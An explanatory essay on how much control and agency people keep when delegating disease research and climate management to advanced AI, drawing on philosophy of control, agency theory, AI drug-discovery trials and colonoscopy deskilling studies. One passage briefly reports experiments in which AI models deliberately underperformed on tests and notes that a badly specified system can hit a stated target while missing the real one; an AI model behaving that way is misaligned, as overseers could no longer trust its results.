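# Human control and agency when global problems are delegated to advanced AI

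## What is delegated, and what control and agency mean

Delegation means giving another agent a task and the authority to make decisions while carrying it out. People have long delegated to doctors, pilots and civil servants, and they now delegate to AI systems too. Some AI developers and writers expect people to hand AI problems that no government has solved, such as curing most diseases, stabilising the climate and allocating resources better than people do. These expectations usually depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, or on AI close to that level.

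Control concerns who could set the outcome in such a future and who could change it later. Agency concerns what people would still do that makes a difference, or whether only leisure and social life would remain. A person can have much of one and little of the other, though the two are easily confused. A shareholder who can dismiss a company's board has considerable control over the company but may do none of its work for years. A nurse on a night shift does things that matter every hour but has almost no say in how the hospital runs.

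### The case for delegating

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes what AI could achieve if everything goes right. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, and he admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk up the benefits. He calls his forecasts guesses, but they are unusually specific, and he gives reasons for them.

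Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can act in every way a person can through a computer. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it runs in millions of copies at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

AI systems in December 2026 meet parts of that specification. The strongest public models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. The public models are not superintelligent, and they still do many kinds of paid professional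 work less well than a competent person. Developers' methods for aligning them (getting them to pursue what people intend) and monitoring them remain imperfect.

Amodei bases his forecast for health on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One of his examples is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that it could edit genes in general. He takes delays like this as a sign that a lack of ingenuity slows discovery more than a lack of money or laboratory time, and he guesses that AI could make discovery at least ten times faster. Medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could make 100 years of progress in one,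 because cells take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

His list of what would follow includes prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He expects the details of the list to be wrong.

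About the economy Amodei is less confident, since so much there depends on what people will accept. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year late in the twentieth century after human planners had pulled a few key levers, and he finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat that. The natural spread of AI-made technology might add another 10%. Together they give what he calls a dream scenario: growth of 20% a year in the developing world. He also expects AI-assisted research to make it far cheaper to limit climate change. (His essay goes on to peace and governance, and to work and meaning.)

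Amodei is somewhat sceptical that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, which is how to plan a whole economy without market prices, and he thinks governments neither will nor should hand their economic policy to such a system even if it could. It is not obvious how this fits with his reference to AI finance ministers. Presumably he has in mind something closer to an adviser, whose plans a government can reject, since he does ask how governments could adopt these systems and keep their self-determination. But an adviser has very different powers from a minister, and one can't tell from a growth forecast which of them produced the growth.

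### Three kinds of delegation

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. The amount of authority transferred varies widely. This section distinguishes three cases. Their names are for convenience and are not established terms.

In delegated search, AI finds candidate answers and people decide whether to use them. For example, a couple delegate a search when they ask an estate agent for a shortlist of flats and then choose one.

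In delegated operation, AI runs a system continuously towards a target that people have set. A household thermostat works in a similar way. Once someone sets it to 20°C, it switches the heating on and off all winter without anyone checking or approving each change.

In delegated choice of aims, AI decides what to pursue and how much weight to give each party's interests. Similarly, an aunt might leave her money to a trustee and tell him to divide it among the family as he thinks best. The trustee then has to decide who should get what, rather than find a way to carry out wishes she already had.

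Tomašev and colleagues list several ways in which tasks differ, and three of them help show why the division matters. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. A mathematical proof is easy to check, so people can accept one from a stranger, while open-ended research requires a trusted delegate or expensive oversight. This matters mostly for search. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the effects, and it matters most for operation, where the system acts in the world before anyone has reviewed what it is doing. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference. For a highly subjective task, even one as small as designing a logo, they think a person has to keep supplying the values throughout the work. At the far end they place fully autonomous agents, which people would have to trust with moral decisions, and they add that people may never choose to permit this.

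Different kinds of delegation can overlap. An estate agent who leaves out every flat on a busy road has judged what the couple care about, and they may never learn that those flats existed. The couple keep what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, but real authority, the effective power over what is decided, shifts to whoever has the information. Setting a thermostat to "comfortable" instead of 20°C likewise delegates a small choice of aims, because the device then sets the target temperature. The label on a delegation therefore reveals little about how much control people keep, and one has to look at what they could still refuse or change.

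### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but they agreed much less on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a philosophical account meant to apply well beyond weapons. In their view, a human presence is not enough, because someone whose whole job is to push a button when a light goes on controls very little.

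Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into necessary conditions for human control of machines.

The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good behaviour so far doesn't establish this, because the condition also covers how the system would behave if circumstances were different. For example, it would have to detect whether children were present at a target and change its behaviour accordingly. One of their illustrations is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. It was reacting to snow, which appeared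 behind most of the wolves in its training photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. That person need not be present when the effects occur. A drunk driver who can no longer steer properly is still responsible for the crash, because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

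A driverless shuttle bus could run between a station and a hospital for a year without hurting anyone and still fail at tracking. This would happen if it braked at zebra crossings because its software reacted to the painted stripes, and every pedestrian on the route had so far crossed there. The bus would not brake for a child who ran out between two parked cars. The operator could restore control by installing better software or by fencing the road so that nobody can cross elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expressly allow the second kind of remedy, which changes the surroundings instead of the machine.

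Now suppose that the engineers know about the stripes and assume the operator will pick a safe route, while the operator accepts full responsibility for the bus and believes it detects people anywhere. Together they have all the understanding that tracing requires, but no single person has all of it, so the condition fails. If the bus hits someone, each side can sincerely blame the other.

Two limits of the account matter for larger delegations. First, a system can meet its conditions for human control and still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, and they count the weapon as being under her control. Second, they leave open whose reasons a system should track. Designers, users, legislators and policy-makers all qualify, so long as they are human. The traffic code settles most of this question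 for a shuttle bus, but if a system allocated medicine among countries, most of the political argument would be about whose reasons are relevant.

### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that people ultimately care about whether they can go on getting what they need and want, whereas much of the writing on loss of control focuses on whether people can constrain an AI system. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, and achieving it must not depend on luck, which rules out winning the lottery.

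Chin and colleagues use a delivery company to illustrate four requirements for control. First, the company must be able to set and reset its goals. When bad weather closes a road, for example, it has to reroute the parcels, delay them or give up on the delivery. Second, it needs a working control loop, in which it senses, decides, intervenes and senses again. Third, it needs enough capacity to deal with disturbances, which Chin and colleagues, following the cybernetics pioneer Ashby, call requisite variety. A heater too weak to warm a room in a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Fourth, the goals of the company's subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with its own. The drivers may dislike the company's plans and have other ambitions, but this is harmless as long as they want to reach the right doors on time.

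Capacity and alignment often conflict. A company that gives its drivers wide discretion can cope with more surprises, but the drivers also have more room to pursue their own aims. Anyone who delegates a hard problem to AI is likely to face the same trade-off, because a system with enough freedom to find an unexpected solution can also do other things nobody expected.

Chin and colleagues define control using a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control of a goal *g* if they have a system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. Someone is in control in general if they only ever choose pairs of goals and systems that return "yes". So a company can control when its parcels arrive without controlling how a driver changes gear, and we can't say whether "people" are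 in control without specifying which people and which goal.

People who stop wanting anything difficult will easily satisfy the general version, because they can reach every goal they still set. Chin and colleagues partly address this problem by treating an inability to set goals in one domain as a partial loss of control. A population that had contentedly lowered its ambitions would still be hard to detect with *f* alone.

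### Where the two accounts disagree

Imagine that a city hands its water network to an AI system. The council sets targets for purity and pressure and revises them when it likes, and the system meets them even during droughts and when pipes burst. The council controls its water supply under the four requirements set out by Chin and colleagues, who state that people can keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling an AI system.

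But suppose the system has rewritten its own procedures many times, and nobody at the council or the supplier can now say what it can do or what side effects to expect. Tracing then fails, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would deny that the network is under meaningful human control, no matter how good the water is. On their view, neither efficiency nor intelligence makes up for the missing human understanding.

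The understanding in question is modest. In *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (2007) observes that a driver gets a car safely to its destination without understanding combustion or transmission. He uses the driver to explain how people can direct their own brains while knowing nothing about neurons, but the point applies to machines as well. The driver does know what the pedals and the wheel will do, while the council in the example lacks even the equivalent of that knowledge.

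Chin and colleagues also hold that whoever or whatever makes the decisions needs a good model of the environment. In the water network, the AI system makes most of the decisions, so that model can be in the system rather than in anybody's head. A defender of tracing could reply that this lack of human understanding weakens the council's grounds for calling the system reliable, which Chin and colleagues also require, since ten good years are evidence only about similar conditions. That reply seems right, and it makes the disagreement smaller in practice than in theory. Some disagreement remains, because a system could be reliable without anyone being in a position to know why.

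The two accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. A flood barrier might close exactly when it should, under engineers who know its limits and answer for it, and still be too low for the worst storm. The tracking and tracing conditions are then met, but the town cannot reliably stay dry. The tracking and tracing account grew out of the fear that nobody would answer for a death, and the other account grew out of the fear that people would stop getting what they need. A large delegation to AI could go wrong in either way.

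### Agency, welfare and acting through others

Agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them with some effect, alone or with others. Welfare is how well a person's life goes, whoever brings that about. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen treats well-being and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which can subsume the other. A doctor who volunteers for an epidemic ward may considerably lower her own welfare while doing what she set out to do, and a cruise passenger may enjoy two weeks in which the crew makes almost every decision.

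Sen combined this distinction with another, between what people achieve and what they are free to achieve. *Agency and capability expansion* (2014) tabulates the four resulting concepts. Agency achievement is the realisation of goals and values that a person chooses and has reason to pursue. Well-being achievement is the quality of the person's life. The other two concepts are the freedoms that correspond to these achievements. Amodei's health forecasts mostly concern well-being, but he also predicts that people will fully control their own weight, appearance and reproduction. This "biological freedom", as he calls it, would be a gain in agency.

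Under the definition above, a person can have an agency achievement even if nothing she did helped to realise her goal, and AI would make this gap more noticeable. Suppose a woman has campaigned against malaria for thirty years, and an AI system then ends it in a way that owes nothing to her work. Her goal is realised, so by the definition she has achieved something as an agent. Finding out what people still do therefore requires looking at their part in the result as well as the result itself.

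Bandura's account fills some of the gap because he begins with action. He defines an agent as someone who intentionally influences their own functioning and circumstances. Agents form intentions, think ahead, hold themselves to standards and examine whether they are going about things the right way. *Agency*, a short summary of the theory, distinguishes three forms. In individual agency, people act on what they can control themselves, as a gardener does. In proxy agency, they influence others who have the resources, knowledge and means to get them what they want, as a client does with a lawyer. In collective agency, they pool what they have and act together, as villagers do when they build a dyke.

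Proxy agency explains why delegation can be an exercise of agency. The client has formed an aim, thought ahead and chosen a means, and she gets something she could not have got alone. She also keeps the years a law degree would have taken, and can spend them on things she would rather do herself. The proxy need not be human, and an AI system that knows more law or biology would let her achieve more.

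Delegation is risky because, by the same definition, people exercise proxy agency only as long as they influence the proxy. A client can influence her lawyer if she knows enough to tell good advice from bad and can take her case to another firm. Otherwise she may still get excellent service, but she depends on the lawyer's goodwill. If he could interfere in her choices whenever he liked, political philosophers would call this domination, even if he never interfered.

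Tomašev and colleagues draw on the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a delegate may have its own motives and may withhold information from the person who delegated the task. They think most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they note experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. Even without a hidden agenda, an AI system whose designers specified the objective badly can score well on the stated target and miss the real one, and a client who cannot judge the work will see only the score.

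Prolonged use of AI can also cause decision-making skills to atrophy, which Chin and colleagues list among the ways people lose control. For Bandura, the foundation of agency is the belief that one's actions can have effects, and people without that belief have little reason to act or persevere. Together, these claims suggest that someone who delegates nearly everything could lose first the skill to assess a proxy and then the confidence to overrule it, though this is an inference that needs its own evidence.

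AI agents can also delegate to humans. Tomašev and colleagues include this case and point to ride-hailing and logistics firms, where software already allocates tasks and sets performance targets for workers. A growing body of research links such systems to stress and worse jobs. The "virtual biologist" on which Amodei's health forecasts depend would direct laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist does with graduate students. A cure might depend on the work of a technician in that laboratory, but she would not have chosen the experiment and might not be able to say why it was worth doing.

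## Disease research: AI finds treatments and people test them

Developing a new medicine requires a long series of decisions. Someone chooses a disease, then a target (usually a protein whose activity a drug might change), then a molecule that acts on the target. Researchers then test the molecule in the laboratory and in trials with people. A regulator decides whether to approve the drug, and a doctor and a patient decide whether to use it. The process takes 10 to 15 years on average, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*. GPT-Rosalind is a drug-research model that OpenAI opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026.

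AI does most of its work near the start of this chain, and that work is largely delegated search. AI systems propose targets and molecules, and people decide which ones to test and use, so how much control people keep depends on how well they can test the proposals.

### Choosing a disease

Insilico Medicine, a drug company that builds its own AI tools, chose to use them on idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that steadily worsens and eventually kills. *AI Meets IPF* gives the company's reasons: more than 3 million people have the disease, the two standard drugs slow the loss of lung function without restoring it, and a drug for a disease of old age might also treat ageing. Another company could have chosen malaria or a rare childhood disease for equally good reasons, and biology could not show which choice was correct.

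Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two research programmes, and both are certain to succeed. The first would cure a fatal childhood disease and give 400 children 50 more healthy years each, or 20,000 years in total. The second would delay heart failure and give 12,000 older people two more healthy years each, or 24,000 years in total.

A minister who wants the largest total will fund the heart programme. Her successor may think it worse for one child to lose 50 years than for 25 pensioners to lose two years each, and he can fund the children's programme without making an arithmetic mistake. If he values each of the children's years at *w* times a pensioner's year, the children's programme comes out ahead when 20,000*w* is greater than 24,000, or when *w* is above 1.2.

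AI can improve the numbers in this example. It might discover that the heart treatment would add only 18 months per person, or 18,000 years in all, which would change the first minister's mind. But it could not discover *w* by studying hearts, because *w* expresses how much one person's claim counts against another's, a problem that goes well beyond medicine. If a ministry asked an AI system which programme to fund, the answer would depend on some value of *w*, and the ministry would have delegated a choice of aims without realising it.

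Superintelligence might make discovery so cheap that the ministry could fund both programmes. The shortage would then be of hospitals that can run trials and patients willing to join them. With 5,000 promising drugs and capacity for 300 trials, someone would still have to choose which drugs to test.

### Finding a target and a molecule

Insilico's target-finding software, PandaOmics, searches biological data and the text of papers and grants for proteins that seem to drive a disease. For lung fibrosis, it ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but nobody had tested a drug against it in fibrosis. Insilico then used generative AI to design molecules that would block the enzyme, which led to a drug called rentosertib. As *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) explains, the molecules had to form hydrogen bonds with one spot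 on TNIK, and the designers added a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for formal preclinical work. This usually takes three to five years according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review, while Insilico itself puts the industry average at two and a half to four. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, another 2026 review, gives a cost of only about $150,000 but warns that both the time and cost figures come from the industry.

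Even if taken at face value, this saves 1.5 to 3.5 years out of 10 to 15. If a superintelligent system found the target and the molecule in an afternoon, it would save three to five years, and each drug would still need another seven to ten. Many more drugs could be tested at the same time. But Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years, which would then be enough time for about one generation of drugs, with little left for researchers to learn from it and build a second. His forecast therefore depends on shortening the tests as well as the search.

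### General-purpose models as protein designers

Insilico used software made for drug discovery. In 2026, AI companies showed that general-purpose models could do some of the same early work by designing small proteins that bind to a larger one. Many medicines work by binding to a protein.

*Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic published on 18 August. The company chose 16 target proteins and asked its model Claude to design 30 binders for each. Claude worked as an agent and chose for itself which specialist design programs to install and run. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and measured the proteins. One target clumped together and gave no usable result. Claude found working binders for 14 of the other 15, and 354 of the 1,320 designs tested (27%) bound to their targets.

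This is about as close as published work comes to an AI system running a laboratory project, but people contributed more than the headline suggests. Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Anthropic's prompt to Claude is roughly 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), as long as a short book. It covers which tools to use and when, what tends to go wrong, and which scores to trust. Specialist programs supplied most of the knowledge of protein physics. The project also used 12,500 hours on high-end AI chips and, by Horsman's estimate, more than $100,000 of laboratory testing. Horsman thinks the real advance is that someone who is not a protein designer can now direct all these tools in ordinary language. That is a gain in what Bandura calls proxy agency, though that person would depend heavily on whoever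 wrote the prompt.

OpenAI tried to do the main design step without the specialist programs. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which the company published on 24 November, reports that its models designed protein structures and sequences using only reasoning and code. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets, and specialist models then filled in the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound, including at least one for every target. In a second experiment, the model rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound.

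Ifeng compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist program. This comparison, like one with Anthropic's 27%, is only a rough guide, because the targets and the ways of selecting candidates differed. Binding is also only an early step toward a treatment, since a protein that binds well can still be toxic or break down before it reaches the right tissue.

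In both projects, people chose the targets and laboratory equipment tested the designs. A superintelligent system would not need a 30,000-token manual and could probably choose better targets than its users. But it would still have to wait for cells and proteins to react.

### The rentosertib trial

Rentosertib has gone further in testing than any of these proteins. After animal studies, 78 healthy volunteers took part in a first safety trial. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial that followed, a small, early test in people who have the disease.

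In the 12-week trial, 71 patients at 22 sites in China were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups of 18 took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the other 17 patients took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

The trial mainly tested safety, measured by the share of patients who had at least one adverse event, meaning any new medical problem during treatment. That share was 72% on the lowest dose, 83% on each of the other two doses and 71% on placebo. Xu and colleagues judged these rates to be similar. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

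The result that attracted attention was the change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6). *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 ml.

Some summaries make this result look firmer than it is. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98.4 ml as a significant improvement over placebo, but it is the change from the patients' own starting point. The gap between the 60 mg group and the placebo group is about 119 ml. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives that gap a 95% interval of about −10 to 250 ml, so the trial does not quite rule out that the drug had no effect on lung capacity.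 The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three treatment groups. Lung capacity is hard to measure, too. *AI Meets IPF* mentions two patients who each had readings more than 600 ml apart before treatment.

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that data on quality of life were "largely inconclusive", though coughing improved in the 60 mg group. Xu and colleagues rightly asked for longer and larger trials, and the result is encouraging enough to justify paying for them. As of April 2026, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had got through phase 3, the large trials that usually decide approval, according to Axios's *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*.

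### Judging a drug that nobody understands

The trial didn't require patients or their doctors to know what TNIK does. Patients were assigned to groups at random, so the groups differed only by accident in age, habits, genes and every other trait, including those nobody had thought to measure. Nobody knew who was taking the drug, so hopes and expectations were similar across the groups too. If the groups' results differ by more than chance can explain, the drug is responsible. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the drug works or who invented it, so it would hold equally well if a superintelligent system designed a molecule that no chemist could understand.

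Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its main mechanism. A trial can show them what a drug does, much as a driver knows what the pedals do without understanding the engine. That may be enough to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since someone can then know the drug's effects and answer for prescribing it.

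Statistics also gives some support to the hope that better drugs would need shorter or smaller trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

*n* = 16(σ/δ)²

patients in each group, where σ is the standard deviation, or how much individual results vary. The intervals in the rentosertib trial imply a σ of about 180 ml. A true effect of 119 ml would therefore call for about 37 patients per group, twice as many as the trial had. An effect half that size would need almost 150, and one of 240 ml only 9. A drug that plainly cured people could prove it in a very small trial.

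Even a very effective drug must be tested on many patients to rule out rare harms. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 54 patients who took rentosertib, that is between 5% and 6%. Ruling out a harm that affects one person in a thousand takes about 3,000 patients.

People therefore still play an important part in disease research. Seventy-one patients accepted an unknown risk, and staff at 22 sites recruited them, examined them and made sure the trial was run properly. No AI, however intelligent, could have replaced the volunteers, because the trial had to show what the drug does in human bodies. But these roles give people little say over what is worth testing, and they may not console a chemist whose own ideas are no longer needed.

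### Slow harms, surrogate measures and simulation

A trial reveals only what happens while someone is looking. From the 1940s doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens and early twenties. A trial that followed the mothers until they gave birth could not have found this. (A controlled trial had in fact shown by 1953 that the drug did not prevent miscarriage, and doctors went on prescribing it, so a good test is not much use to people who ignore it.)

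AI could make slow harms harder to trace. If hundreds of new drugs arrived within a few years and many patients took several of them, a rise in some illness ten years later would have many possible causes. AI might also be very good at separating those causes, so the net effect is unclear. Either way, it seems clear that somebody would have to maintain records and keep some people off each drug long enough to allow a comparison.

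Trials also go wrong when they measure the wrong thing. To save time, researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. In the 1980s many doctors gave drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, reasonably assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this assumption and found that more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on placebo, even though both drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

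Lung capacity is a surrogate too. It predicts survival in lung fibrosis, but a drug could raise it for 12 weeks without helping anyone live longer. A powerful search makes this problem worse. A system that screens a billion molecules for the one that most improves a 12-week reading will find some that improve the lungs, but it may also find some that improve the reading without improving the lungs. The harder it searches, the more of these it is likely to find. Trials can address this by measuring deaths, or how far patients can walk and whether they feel better, but that usually takes longer.

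If a drug would save 50,000 lives a year, each extra year of trials means 50,000 more deaths. A system that could predict the trials' outcome from a simulated body would make that delay hard to defend. Regulators have already moved some way towards replacing animal tests with simulation, though replacing human trials would be a much larger step. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs, partly by using AI models of toxicity.

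The evidence for taking it is currently weak. OpenAI itself wrote in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer-only tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether a better score means a more useful protein. In OpenAI's November results, an unreleased model met the computational criteria of a protein design benchmark with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but Ifeng notes that these scores have not yet been confirmed in the laboratory.

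A superintelligent system might build a far better simulation, and people could partly check it by having it predict the results of several hundred trials in advance, then comparing its predictions with the actual results. A long run of correct predictions would be a good reason to trust it for similar drugs, but a weaker reason to trust it for drugs that work in an entirely new way, which are the kind people most hope to get from superintelligence.

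Replacing trials with simulation would also remove an independent check on the drug. A trial measures how real patients respond, which the drug's designer can't influence. If one AI system both designs the drug and simulates the patients, the same mistake about biology can go unnoticed in both steps. A compromise would be to use simulation to pick doses and discard poor candidates, then release the remaining drugs to regions in random order, so that the regions still waiting serve as the comparison. People would get the drugs sooner, and the drugs would still be tested independently.

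### Approval and prescription

Regulators decide whether a drug's benefits justify its harms. Trials supply the facts, but deciding how much liver damage is acceptable in exchange for easier breathing is another value judgement, and patients disagree about it. A superintelligent system could read an application in minutes and find errors that a committee would miss. If it also recommended a verdict, the regulator would keep its formal authority, but would have real authority only if its staff could sometimes find grounds to disagree. Reviewers of AI in every field face the same difficulty.

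An approved drug still has to compete with older ones. The two older fibrosis drugs are about to lose their patents and become cheaper, which would make them hard to displace, according to *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* in Drug Discovery News. So what patients receive will depend partly on insurers and health services, which have their own budgets.

Finally, a doctor recommends a treatment and the patient accepts or refuses it. AI may soon be better than most doctors at predicting who will benefit, but a patient who can't tolerate diarrhoea can still refuse the drug, and doesn't need to understand TNIK to do so. This control is real, but it covers only one person's treatment, and it is worth most to patients who have another option.

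### Endoscopists after months of AI use

A drug trial works even if nobody involved could have invented the drug. Other checks in medicine depend on a doctor's ability to spot disease, and using AI might weaken that ability. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

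*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well endoscopists who regularly use such software perform without it. Four Polish centres had introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

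Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four centres, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The Polish colonoscopy study is weaker evidence of lost skill than it looks. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The mix of patients may have changed, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends looking while pulling the camera out.

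The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3% in the second period, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. Lost skill can explain both falls if the software made up for only part of the loss. But different patients or a faster pace could also explain both, without any loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

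Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and add that detection rates fell most at the centres where they started highest, which could be partly a return to normal after a lucky period. In the study's favour, the later patients were more often men and more often sedated, both of which should have raised the detection rate, though they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal, and Scientific American reports that Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, wants more studies to confirm it.

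Mori has since taken part in a study that found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced endoscopists, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced group's final rate was no better than its first, so they had neither lost nor gained skill.

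The two studies used different software and different measures, and some of the less experienced Norwegians did very few examinations in the last phase. Still, the Norwegian data make a loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely for experienced doctors, though a smaller one is possible. Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. If AI did cause the Polish fall, lapses of attention are a better explanation than forgetting, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. A lasting loss seems most likely in doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI from the first day, and neither study included any.

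Detection is a surrogate measure, so finding more cancer with AI does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection software reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it. Many of the extra adenomas the software finds are tiny, and doctors who use it remove between 11% and 39% more polyps that turn out to be harmless.

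Both groups of researchers could measure unassisted performance only because someone had switched the software off. A hospital that always left it on could not tell how its endoscopists would cope if the software failed, or whether they still performed better with it than without it.

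## Climate stabilisation: running a system that is dangerous to stop

AI could help stabilise the climate in two different ways. It could make clean technology better and cheaper, and people would then adopt it one purchase at a time. It could also manage the planet's temperature, year after year, by adjusting how much sunlight reaches the ground. This second role would be delegated operation on a global scale, and it could be very hard to stop.

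### Batteries and electricity grids

Suppose an AI system designs a battery that costs half as much as today's best. This is delegated search, as in drug discovery, but a battery is easier to test than a drug. A bus company can buy fifty, run them through a winter and go back to diesel if they fail. A company in the next city can wait for the results. Neither needs anyone else's agreement, though thousands of such decisions would add up to a large cut in emissions.

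Running an electricity grid is closer to delegated operation, because supply has to match demand every second and nobody can approve each adjustment. A capable AI system might reduce the gas burned by charging cars when the wind blows. A country that relied on it for years would struggle without it, and a bad fault could black out several cities. But other countries' grids would mostly keep running, the operators could bring back older software one region at a time, and grid engineers already plan how to restart a network after a total shutdown.

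Nobody can try out a global temperature in one city first, and a country that dislikes it can't opt out.

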